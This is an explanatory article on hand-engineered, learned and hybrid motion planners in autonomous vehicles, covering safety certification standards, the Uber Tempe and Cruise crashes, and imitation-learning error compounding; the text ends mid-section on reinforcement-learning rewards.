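# Hand-engineered and learned planners in safety-certified vehicles and robots

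## What planners do and what safety certification asks

A planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle or robot that decides where the machine should move next. Engineers build planners in two main ways. They can write the rules, the search procedure and the scoring of possible movements in readable code. Or they can train a model, usually a neural network, on recordings of human driving or by trial and error in simulation, so that its choices depend on learned parameters that nobody wrote. Much of the early work relied on written rules. Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks, traces its software back to Odin, a Ford Escape hybrid that in 2007 drove itself through intersections and roundabouts using if-then logic. Torc and several of its competitors have since moved towards learning. But vehicles and industrial machines also have to satisfy safety standards, and the engineers who wrote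 those standards had readable software in mind.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a delivery van has stopped 20 metres ahead of a self-driving car, in the same lane of a street with one lane each way. Perception software first turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, in which the van is a box with a position, size, heading and speed of zero. Prediction software then estimates what will happen in the next few seconds. The van will probably stay put, and an oncoming cyclist will pass it in about four seconds. The planner uses the scene and these predictions to compute a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. The car might stop behind the van, or it might wait for the cyclist to pass and then steer around the van. Finally, control software converts the trajectory into steering, throttle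 and brake commands and corrects the car when it strays.

Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, a post for the robotaxi company Motional, describes this chain as modular and orderly to debug. Motional left it, Hu writes, because each stage passes on only the information engineers chose, and because small errors in perception grow as they move through prediction into planning. Both problems could arise with the van. If perception outputs only a box, the planner has no access to the hazard lights or the open rear door, from which a human driver would infer that the van is not about to move. If the box is too narrow, the trajectory passes too close to the van.

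*Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) divides planning into three layers: mission planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to wait or overtake) and local planning (the smooth curve to follow around a van). These layers depend on one another. If the behaviour planner chooses to overtake without checking for a drivable gap, the local planner may be unable to find a path, so in practice the behaviour planner may have to solve part of the local planning problem first.

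*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists exactly what enters and leaves a planner, in an experiment that swapped one planner for another and left everything else unchanged. The planner received the tracked road users with six seconds of forecast motion, a map of the space that vehicles will probably occupy, a map of the drivable surface, the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and a navigation command (left, right or straight). It produced six points half a second apart, covering three seconds of intended driving. In one test scene, a car was standing 20 metres ahead. The original planner belonged to UniAD, an end-to-end model, which is a network trained as a whole to go from sensor data to a trajectory. It drove into the standing car after four seconds. The best hand-written replacement, working from the same perception, went round it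 on the left. One scene is little evidence of which kind drives better, but it does show that the planner can be at fault when perception is not.

### Hand-engineered, learned and hybrid planners

In a hand-engineered planner, people write the rules, the search procedure and the cost function, which is the formula that ranks possible movements. A compact example is PDM-Closed, which *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The planner follows the centre line of the lane and generates fifteen candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions (centred, a metre left or a metre right). It simulates each candidate and scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort. If the simulation contains a collision within two seconds, the car brakes.

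In a learned planner, a trained model selects the movement. A hybrid planner combines learned proposals with hand-written selection, refinement or checks. Le Large and colleagues built one by running PDM-Closed alongside the mostly learned planner FlowDrive*. Hand-written code discards any trajectory with a predicted at-fault collision, then selects the better-scoring trajectory that remains, or orders an emergency stop if none remains.

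Purely hand-engineered and purely learned planners are rarer than the labels suggest. The hand-written planners in Look's experiment take their cost weights from a random search over 120 recorded scenes, so they also depend on data. UniAD's learned planner ends with an optimisation step that moves the trajectory away from space that other vehicles will probably occupy. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) reports that, in practice, developers often use learning only to choose the manoeuvre and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, expects that any system sold as end-to-end will turn out not to be so in practice. Aurora, the trucking company behind that statement, sells a hybrid, so the prediction warrants some scepticism, but the mixed planners described above support it.

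### Inspection, verification and explanation

Arguments about planners often treat these three words as interchangeable. PDM-Closed and the van are enough to pull them apart.

Inspection means reading a system's design, code or parameters to judge what it will do. An engineer who reads that PDM-Closed never moves more than a metre off the centre line can tell, without running the planner, that it will not overtake a van standing in the middle of the lane. Both vehicles are around two metres wide, so moving over by a metre does not clear the van, and the car will wait until the van drives off.

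Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that a system meets a stated requirement. "Cause no collisions" is a requirement, and Le Large and colleagues counted collisions on nuPlan, a benchmark that recreates recorded traffic in simulation. PDM-Closed had 25 at-fault collisions. So did FlowDrive*. The planner that anyone can read broke the requirement exactly as often as the mostly learned one, and the same test worked on both. (Safety standards list code review among the methods of verification, which is probably one reason people confuse the two.)

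An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output. For PDM-Closed, it might be that all fifteen candidate trajectories stopped behind the van and the selected one did so most comfortably. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) points out that rule-based planners generate the material for such an account as they run, because the active constraints, candidates, safety checks and scores are all part of the computation that selects the trajectory. An explanation drawn from that record is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the output. A network trained both to drive and to comment on its driving can produce a fluent sentence about the van that does not describe what determined the steering. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report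 ISO/IEC TR 5469, likewise warns that information about a decision can be clear and coherent but wrong.

Readability also declines with size. According to the same document, even decision trees, which engineers usually consider readable, soon become too complex for people to understand in real applications. Hu reports a similar problem at Motional, where rules conflicted and interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. One person can understand fifteen candidates and a scoring formula, but may not be able to understand a production rule base for city driving.

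### How requirements reach the code

Functional safety, the branch of engineering behind most of the relevant standards, starts from possible harm and works down to the code. For the van, engineers might first list hazards, one of which is that the car drives into a stationary vehicle. They rate the risk, and the rating determines an integrity level, which sets how rigorously they must develop the function that prevents the collision. They then write a requirement, for example that the planner shall output no trajectory passing within half a metre of a detected stationary object. Programmers write a function to meet it, and testers write tests for it. A record links each step to the next, so an assessor can trace the hazard to particular lines of code, or a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

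Look's planners contain a rule that an assessor could work with. The path search must treat standing vehicles as obstacles and go around them, except for a stopped vehicle centred in the car's own lane and aligned with it. That vehicle may only be waiting in traffic, so a later stage deals with it. An assessor may well dislike the exception, but because it is explicit, the assessor can make the developer justify and test it.

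The grades exist because software fails differently from hardware. A relay wears out at random, at a rate engineers can estimate. A programming mistake is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return, and it can be removed only by changing the design or the process that produced it. Standards therefore control software largely by setting how rigorously people must specify, review and test it, and how independent the assessor must be.

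Three standards matter most here. IEC 61508 covers industrial equipment in general, with safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. ISO 26262 adapts it for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, with levels A to D that depend on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Its 2011 edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, has since been replaced, but it already included the opening steps of defining the system, analysing its hazards and then drawing up a safety concept. DO-178C covers aircraft software, with levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

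Developers can gather the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the car does not hit stationary vehicles on city streets below 50 km/h. The evidence might be test results and a code review, and the argument must show why they support the claim, even for streets nobody tested. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers traditionally reason downward from a fixed specification. Lee and colleagues hold that AI breaks this pattern because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. They are mainly concerned with generative models that have open-ended uses. A driving network with frozen weights and a fixed operational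 design domain (the roads, speeds and weather it is meant for) departs less from the pattern, but it also lacks a line-by-line specification.

### Where learned weights fall out of the chain

A learned planner has no function that keeps the car half a metre from stationary objects. Instead, all of its weights may contribute to every trajectory. The Bureau of Indian Standards document attributes this problem to the specification. The training data and the formula that scores the network during training replace the specification, so there are no individual statements to trace behaviour back to.

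Engineers normally give each risk its own countermeasure and check each one separately. With a network, they might add ten thousand clips of cars passing stopped vans without being able to predict whether behaviour at bus stops would get worse. Torc describes how fixing one scenario in an end-to-end model can cause regressions in others. Networks are also harder to test. Ordinary code is structured roughly like the problem it solves, so a tester who has exercised every branch has learned something about coverage. A network has no comparable branches, and running all of its arithmetic shows almost nothing about which street scenes it can handle.

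Existing standards still cover parts of a neural network system, including the libraries that multiply the matrices, the compiler, the chip, and parameters that engineers set by hand or can analyse after training. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how well it fits these standards. Class I fits them fully. Class II fits them in part, and additional methods can make up the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, as set out in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to Class I software directly and to Class II software in combination with a further specification written for AI. Whether a planner belongs in Class II or Class III therefore matters a good deal for certification. The class depends on what methods exist for checking the planner, and not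 simply on whether it was trained.

### What "certified" can mean

Under type approval, which Europe and Japan use, an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. Type-approval authorities can apply a UN regulation on automated driving. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, so a vehicle can be certified without any official examining its planner. The regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) concluded that, unless Congress acted, companies rather than the government would determine when self-driving cars were safe enough for public roads.

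Individual components can also be certified. Gofore (2025), a consultancy, describes how outside bodies such as Germany's TÜVs assess products against IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards document mentions TensorRT, a tool that converts trained networks into a form that runs efficiently, as certified. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a neural planner as running on certified software even if no one had certified the planner. An operating permit lets a particular company run specific vehicles in a specific place. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Aviation has its own approval system, with separate standards work on machine learning.

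### The claim about hand-engineered planners

The usual argument for keeping hand-engineered planners is that fielded systems need them because no other kind can be inspected and certified. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes almost the same argument, saying that rule-based planners endure because they guarantee safety and are easy to audit. Torc calls hand-coded rules inherently verifiable and says they support a safety case. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) agrees that hand-written rules are readable but says they scale poorly to complex or unfamiliar situations.

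These statements combine separate claims about performance, proof, approval and explanation, and some could be true while others are false. A readable planner has to drive well enough to be worth keeping, and if learned planners avoid many more crashes, insisting on readability leads to more deaths. The claim about proof needs checking, since PDM-Closed had 25 collisions. A car can behave unsafely even when people can read its rules, and mathematical methods might prove some properties of a network that no person can read. Approval depends on what authorities and assessors require, which could be a readable planner or could be test results and a well-run development process. The claim about explanation needs evidence that an account of why the car stopped behind the van adds anything to a safety case, and that only hand-engineered planners can give a faithful one.

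Even if hand-written code is easier to verify and get approved, it could serve as a runtime checker instead of the planner. The checker would be a separate component that accepts or rejects each trajectory a learned planner proposes. Ilievski and colleagues guessed in 2019 that high-performing, safe systems would end up with programmed logic supervising learned components. If they were right, the arguments for readable code still hold, but they mostly don't justify hand-engineering the planner.

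## How hand-engineered planners decide and what inspecting them shows

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), one of the simplest hand-engineered planners, is a single equation that computes a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Researchers have since used it to drive simulated cars, and PDM-Closed runs it fifteen times in every planning cycle.

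### The Intelligent Driver Model

The acceleration a is

    a = a_max × [1 − (v/v0)^4 − (s*/s)^2]

where s*, the gap the car should be keeping at that moment, is

    s* = s0 + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max × b))

Three of these quantities come from measurement: the car's speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s and the closing speed Δv. Engineers choose the rest. v0 is the target speed on an empty road, a_max is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable braking rate. T is the time gap to keep behind the vehicle ahead, and s0 is the distance to leave when both vehicles are stopped.

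Inside the square brackets, the 1 stands for full acceleration. The speed term, (v/v0)^4, is close to zero at low speed and reaches 1 at the target speed, so acceleration fades out as the car approaches that speed. An exponent of 1 would make acceleration fade from the start, and a very large exponent would keep it constant almost until the target speed. Treiber and colleagues chose 4 as a realistic value in between. The gap term, (s*/s)^2, is small when the gap is large and grows quickly once the real gap is shorter than the desired one.

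Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a target of 20 m/s, and a car 40 metres ahead is doing 10 m/s. With T at 1.5 seconds, s0 at 2 metres, a_max at 1 m/s² and b at 1.5 m/s², the desired gap is 2 metres, plus 22.5 for the time gap and about 30.6 because the cars are closing at 5 m/s, or about 55 metres in total. The speed term is 0.32 and the gap term is (55/40)², or 1.90. The acceleration is therefore 1 − 0.32 − 1.90, so the car brakes at about 1.2 m/s².

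The car brakes because it is closing on the car ahead, as a simple calculation shows. If the car ahead were also doing 15 m/s, the closing-speed term would be zero, the desired gap would drop to 24.5 metres and the car would accelerate gently, at 0.3 m/s².

Treiber and colleagues also describe IDM as collision-free. The reasoning starts with the minimum constant braking rate a car needs to stop before a standing obstacle, which is v²/2s at speed v and distance s. When the closing-speed term dominates, IDM brakes at the square of that rate divided by b, the comfortable braking rate, here 1.5 m/s². At 20 m/s and 200 metres from the obstacle, the required rate is 1 m/s² but IDM brakes at 0.67 m/s², so the required rate rises. At 100 metres, the required rate is 2 m/s² and IDM brakes at 2.7 m/s², so the required rate falls. In both cases, the braking rate moves towards 1.5 m/s².

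But nothing in the equation limits how hard the car can brake. If an obstacle appears 10 metres in front of a car doing 15 m/s, the same formula calls for 84 m/s². A car on a dry road manages about 9. The proof is about the equation, and it carries over to a real car only while the obstacle is visible early enough. (Formal rules for safe distances, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, include explicit assumptions about braking for this reason.)

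### PDM-Closed, step by step

IDM has no way of choosing a lane or moving sideways, and it considers only the vehicle directly ahead. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built PDM-Closed around it to deal with some of this. The previous section outlined the planner, and the full procedure is:

1. It searches the map, which stores lanes as a connected graph, for a sequence of lanes that follows the route, and extracts their centre line.
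2. It forecasts every other road user for eight seconds by assuming that each one keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It produces the fifteen proposals, each four seconds long, by running IDM with target speeds of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit, on the centre line and a metre to either side.
4. It simulates how the car would actually move if it tried to follow each proposal. A standard controller steers a simplified model of the car, which may drift off the intended line.
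5. It scores the simulated movements.
6. It selects the best proposal and extends it to eight seconds, or replaces it with emergency braking if a collision is near.

The planner uses five target speeds because Dauner and colleagues found, while tuning plain IDM, that a single one made the car either too aggressive or too slow, depending on the scene. Removing the planner's crude forecasts lowered its closed-loop score on the nuPlan benchmark more than removing the choice of speeds or the sideways offsets did.

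Someone who reads these steps can predict some of the planner's mistakes. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb has a speed of zero, so the forecast leaves her at the kerb for the full eight seconds, and no proposal slows down in case she steps out. The planner also never changes lanes. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempted lane changes often ended in collisions while the car was between lanes.

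Step 6 shows the risk of reading a planner's description instead of its code. According to the main text of the planner's paper, it brakes whenever it expects a collision within two seconds. But according to Le Large and colleagues, who incorporated the planner into their own system, the emergency brake works only below 5 m/s (18 km/h), and it brakes at just 4.05 m/s², nuPlan's threshold for comfortable braking. Above 5 m/s, the car follows its best-scoring proposal even if that proposal is predicted to end in a crash.

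### Searches, lattices, optimizers and state machines

Other hand-engineered planners generate movements differently. Look built sixteen planners by pairing four ways of finding a path with four ways of deciding when to reach each point on it. The delivery van from the previous section can show how the main ones differ.

A* (pronounced "A star") divides the street into a grid, blocks the cells too close to obstacles and finds the shortest route through the rest. That route can include corners too sharp for a car to take. Hybrid A* avoids them by searching over positions and headings together. It joins short arcs that the steering can follow and checks that the car's whole outline clears the obstacles.

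A Frenet lattice planner measures position as distance along a reference line and sideways distance from it. It generates smooth curves with different sideways offsets, durations and final speeds, then discards those that collide. It gives each remaining curve a combined score for comfort, speed, distance from the line and closeness to other road users, and returns the curve with the best score. PDM-Closed applies the same idea to a small, fixed set of fifteen proposals.

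Trajectory optimization starts with a guess instead of a menu of options, and keeps adjusting the steering and acceleration as long as small changes lower the total cost over the next three seconds. Passing the van on the left and stopping behind it can both be solutions that no small change improves. Look therefore starts the optimizer from several guesses (the path itself, copies shifted left and right, and a braking profile) and keeps the collision-free result with the lowest total cost. Which way the car goes thus depends on the starting guesses as well as the cost function, which a reviewer who studies only the cost function will miss.

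State machines and behaviour trees usually sit above these methods and choose the manoeuvre. A state machine might have the states "follow lane", "wait", "overtake" and "return to lane", with written conditions for moving between them. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions as branches and works through them in a set order every cycle, so braking for a person can always come before overtaking. *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) notes that state machines for driving are hard to maintain. Engineers split them into hierarchies, and then often need tables of precedence to set which machine takes priority.

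### What engineers gain from readable code

Bouchard and colleagues replaced the state machine with a set of if-then rules and tested the planner over 110 km of public roads, where it drove around parked cars and made unprotected left turns. It has 330 rules for choosing a manoeuvre and 16 for setting the manoeuvre's details. People defined the rules' vocabulary and labelled 683 example scenes with the correct behaviour. An algorithm then added conditions to the rules until they reproduced every label. The rules are therefore partly learned from data, but a person can read all of them.

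One benefit is that each decision has a repeatable cause. In one example, the car approaches a junction with a stop line while a pedestrian is on the crossing. Three rules apply: keep to the speed limit, stop at the end of the lane because someone is on the crossing, and stop at the stop line. The planner keeps the most cautious type of manoeuvre, which is stopping, and a rule in the second layer then selects the stop line over the end of the lane. Given the same scene, the planner will always make the same choice for the same reason. Some hand-written planners are not repeatable by default. One of Look's path searches grows a tree of random points, so an engineer can reproduce its output only by using the same random numbers.

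Readable rules also make requirement tracing practical. For each rule, the Waterloo software can list the labelled scenes in which that rule contributes to the decision, and the algorithm rejects rules that no scene triggers. Developers can use these scenes to show an assessor why a rule exists, and if they change the correct behaviour for a scene, they can find the rules affected. A full safety process would need more, because requirements must also cover cases that are not among the labelled scenes.

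Structural coverage measures how much of the code a set of tests has exercised. Different coverage measures require different tests of PDM-Closed's emergency brake, which operates if the planner predicts a collision within two seconds and the car is below 5 m/s. Statement coverage, the weakest common measure, requires tests to run every line, and a single test with a slow car about to hit something would do that here. Branch coverage adds a test in which the brake stays off. Modified condition/decision coverage, which DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software, also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This means writing a test in which the car is about to crash at, say, 10 m/s and the emergency brake does nothing. The tester has to enter that as the expected result and will probably question it.

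Developers can also repair the rules locally. When the Waterloo car does something wrong, they look up which rules fired and which labelled scenes justify those rules. They check whether perception was to blame, remove irrelevant details from the new scene, label it and let the algorithm refine the rules until they give the right result for every labelled scene. Bouchard and colleagues note that adding the scene does not guarantee a fix even for the original case, so the developers rerun it and repeat the cycle if necessary. The method does guarantee that the rules still give the right results for the old labelled scenes, which is much more assurance than a developer gets from retraining a network.

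### Where reading stops helping

With 330 manoeuvre rules, about 54,000 pairs might apply at once, which is more than anyone will review. Ranking the manoeuvres by caution settles the conflicts but can make the car too cautious, which led to about 21 of the safety driver's 58 interventions in those 110 km. When the tracking software could not tell whether a vehicle was parked or creeping forward, the car waited in case that vehicle had priority, and sometimes it stayed stuck. The fault arises when a cautious rule is combined with an uncertain measurement, so a reviewer could approve the rule without seeing the problem.

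Numerical weights are even harder to interpret. Le Large and colleagues score trajectories with a weight of 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. An engineer can read these weights but has to run the planner to find out how close the car will come to a particular cyclist. A production planner can have hundreds of such weights. Weights tuned in one setting can also perform badly in another. One of Look's methods fixes the path and searches only for a speed along it. Look tuned its weights on recorded drives, then ran it unchanged in a simulator where each run starts at 1 m/s. With those weights, the car barely accelerated and covered little of the route, even though the search procedure was readable.

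Hand-engineered planners are also limited by perception. A rule that stops the car when someone is on the crossing works only if the perception system detects that person. PDM-Closed's results on nuPlan come from a simulator that supplies a detailed map and every object's position without error, and Dauner and colleagues note that a real car may not have either. In most current vehicles, trained networks produce the description of the scene, so even a fully readable planner depends on components that nobody can read in the same way.

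Finally, some situations have no rule. About 37 of the 58 interventions on the Waterloo drive happened outside the planner's operational design domain, mostly because of animals, bicycles, three-wheelers and heavy vehicles that the prototype could not detect. The developers had tried to mark the boundary of that domain in the rules. Of the 330 manoeuvre rules, 111 trigger an emergency stop, although 63 of those only check that the input data make sense. Structural coverage does not reveal a missing rule, because tests can exercise every line of a program even if none of those lines deals with bicycles.

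### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

Accidents can come from rules that people can read, as the first pedestrian death involving an automated test car shows. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at 63 km/h in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. The investigators also explained in plain English the rules the software had used to handle the pedestrian.

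The system predicted where an object would go from its type and its previous positions. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It treated objects of unknown type as standing still. Pedestrians near a crossing could have the goal of crossing the road, but pedestrians elsewhere had no goal, and the software could predict their path only from their measured speed, for as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as one. The NTSB's timeline shows the effect:

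| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
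| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, as if she were stationary, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. A braking rule then applied. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually.

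Only the braking rule is strictly part of the planner, and the others are part of prediction. But people had designed all of them and could describe them, so they are a fair test of what inspection can do.

Inspection could easily have found that the software lacked handling for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber already knew about these pedestrians. Its operator training covered them, operators reported meeting them occasionally, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. If anyone had written the requirement "predict the path of a pedestrian crossing away from a crossing" and tried to trace it to code, they would have found very little code implementing it. But someone had to write the requirement first, and Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to make sure of that.

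The danger of discarding an object's history when its classification changes is harder to spot by reading the code. A reviewer might well have accepted the rule, since the past movements of a supposed car could mislead a prediction about a bicycle. The rule becomes dangerous when the classification keeps changing, and a reviewer could not learn from the prediction code how often that happened. Replaying recordings of people pushing bicycles at night probably would have shown it.

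Uber had deliberately added the delay before braking to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It relied on the operator during the delay, but the system did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The report does not record whether sudden braking caused any of these.

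Reading the limits would also have shown that braking, capped at 5 m/s³, takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². The software identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a simple calculation from the logged speeds, a car that kept to those limits would have hit the woman at roughly 50 to 55 km/h even with no delay. The time lost to bad predictions therefore mattered more than the delay. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully about two seconds before impact could have stopped in time.

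Inspection helped much more after the crash, because investigators could match each wrong prediction to the rule behind it and Uber could change those rules individually. Uber kept the tracking history when an object's type changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the delay, permitted hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and raised to 20 m/s³ the limit on how quickly braking could increase. Uber reported that software from September 2018, run on the recorded sensor data, would have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. However, Uber ran the test itself, and the new version contained other changes too. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it based this on driving at no more than 40 km/h. The car in the crash was travelling at 72 km/h before it began to slow for a turn.

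### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. According to Fortune (2024), the system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact before it started to pull over.

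Pulling over after a side impact is sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. A reviewer who read that rule would probably have approved it. But reading it would not have revealed that the system could mistake a person under the car for a side impact. That error occurred before the rule was applied, and the rule would look the same whether a hand-written test or a trained network had made the error.

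A reviewer could have found a weakness by asking what happens when the car misclassifies a collision. Staying put after a minor side impact blocks a lane, while pulling over after running someone down may drag them. The second mistake is so much worse that the car should move only when it has good evidence that nobody is underneath. Either Cruise's software had no such condition or the condition failed. Engineers usually find gaps like this through hazard analysis, working through possible failures one at a time. Readable code makes that work easier, but engineers still have to think of the possibility that someone is under the car.

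The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response on behalf of the company and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. When Cruise published the findings, it acknowledged that more than 100 employees also knew, including some who briefed officials that day. The company separately commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause.

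Much less of this reached the regulators. In the first meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the whole accident but did not mention the dragging aloud, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. An assessor who depends on the developer for code and logs can inspect only what the developer hands over.

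## How learned planners decide and what can be read from them

After the Tempe crash, investigators looked up the planner's written rules. A learned planner has no such rules, but engineers can examine what they trained it on, such as recordings of human drivers or a formula that scores its driving, and log its outputs while it runs. How much a reviewer can learn depends heavily on the design. Some planners output only the next steering and speed command, while others also output scores for the alternatives, predictions of where each would lead, or a written rationale.

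### Imitation learning and compounding errors

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert, often a human driver. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each moment of a recorded drive as a separate training example. The network receives the scene and outputs a movement, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between that movement and the driver's. If the recordings contain thousands of drivers who let a cyclist pass before pulling out around a van, the network will learn to do much the same.

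If the network steers slightly too far left while passing the van, the car ends up somewhere the human drivers rarely went. The training data therefore contain few examples of how to get back, and the network's next output will probably be worse.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly mistakes can compound. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at any one step, measured on scenes from the expert's own driving, and let T be the number of steps in the drive. The expected number of mistakes can grow as εT², because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can lead to mistakes at up to T steps after it. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The bound therefore does not rule out a mistake at every step on the road,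 even for a network that is wrong only 1% of the time on the recordings. If one mistake did not lead to others, the expected number would be 0.01 × 100 = 1.

The bound is loose in this example. On some drives the first mistake comes late or not at all, so a car that never recovers from its first mistake would spend an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off course. That is still about 37 times the number expected from the error rate on the recordings.

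Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The network drives, the expert labels the scenes the network reaches with the correct action, and the developers add those labels to the training data, retrain and repeat. Training now covers the states that the planner reaches, and the bound falls to uεT. Here u is the largest total loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When u is 1, the bound is 1 mistake in 100 steps. An expert can easily correct a small drift on a wide road, so u is small there, but no expert can undo a turn into the path of a lorry. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound returns to 100 mistakes.

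Theorists have since disagreed about how much plain imitation suffers. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that errors need only grow in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner uses one network for every step, and training penalises the network according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. Under those conditions, DAgger has no general advantage. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such results assume the learner can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible for chess moves but not for steering angles. They construct worst-case problems in which a network with smooth, deterministic outputs makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the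 controlled system settles down by itself after a disturbance. In one of Foster and colleagues' tests, however, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions did not perform worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that errors compound less if the network commits to several actions at a time, and they proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations help too.

Compounding errors probably still cause crashes in current models. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) studied SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, and found that collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes on one simulated benchmark. SimLingo often came within two seconds of a collision when it drove, but its training data contained far fewer such moments. The researchers applied a form of DAgger with PDM-Lite as the expert. PDM-Lite is a hand-written planner with access to the exact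 positions of everything in the simulator.

In about 30% of the scenes leading up to a crash, following the plan of this expert, PDM-Lite, would still have ended in a collision. PDM-Lite keeps to a fixed route and mostly reacts by braking, which does not help when the car is already too close to stop. Zhong and colleagues therefore let it swerve, and restricted its information to what SimLingo's cameras could have shown. A reviewer can find faults like these by reading PDM-Lite's rules, but cannot assume that the network reproduces the rules.

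The least readable imitation planners output only a single trajectory. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a planner that scores every trajectory in a fixed library. If the car pulls out too early, an engineer can check whether waiting scored nearly as high as pulling out or much lower. The scores do not show why the planner preferred to pull out.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation

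In reinforcement learning, the planner tries actions in a simulator instead of copying an expert. A reward formula scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to higher total scores more likely. Because the planner learns from situations its own actions produce, it gets a lot of practice at recovering from mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows this with two versions of the same model, both starting close to the edge of a road. The version trained by reinforcement learning slowed down and steered back towards the lane, while the version trained by imitation drifted off the road.

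People write the reward formula, and it can be short. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use

    reward = progress × penalty factors − terminal penalty

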